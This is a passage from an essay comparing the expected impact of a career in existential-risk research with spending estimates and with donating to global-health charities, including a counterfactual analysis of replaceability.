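The career estimates are also much higher than the spending estimate implies. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year in salary and overheads, or $8 million over 40 years. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, then $8 million lowers it by 1 in 12.5 million. The 2015 chain puts a researcher's effect at 19 to 150 times that, and *Microdooms* puts it at about 600 times. Part of the gap could be real, since Greaves and MacAskill meant their spending estimate as a minimum and a good researcher may be worth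 much more than her salary. The rest probably reflects optimism about what one more person can do.

Even at 1 in 12.5 million, the career would save 640 living people in expectation, eight times as many as giving $10,000 a year. But the $8 million spent on employing her could have saved 1,600 if it had gone to the charities. Whether her career does more good than the alternative depends on who else would have taken the job and how her employer would otherwise have spent the money. If the employer would have left the post empty and spent nothing on global health, she can take credit for nearly all of the 640.
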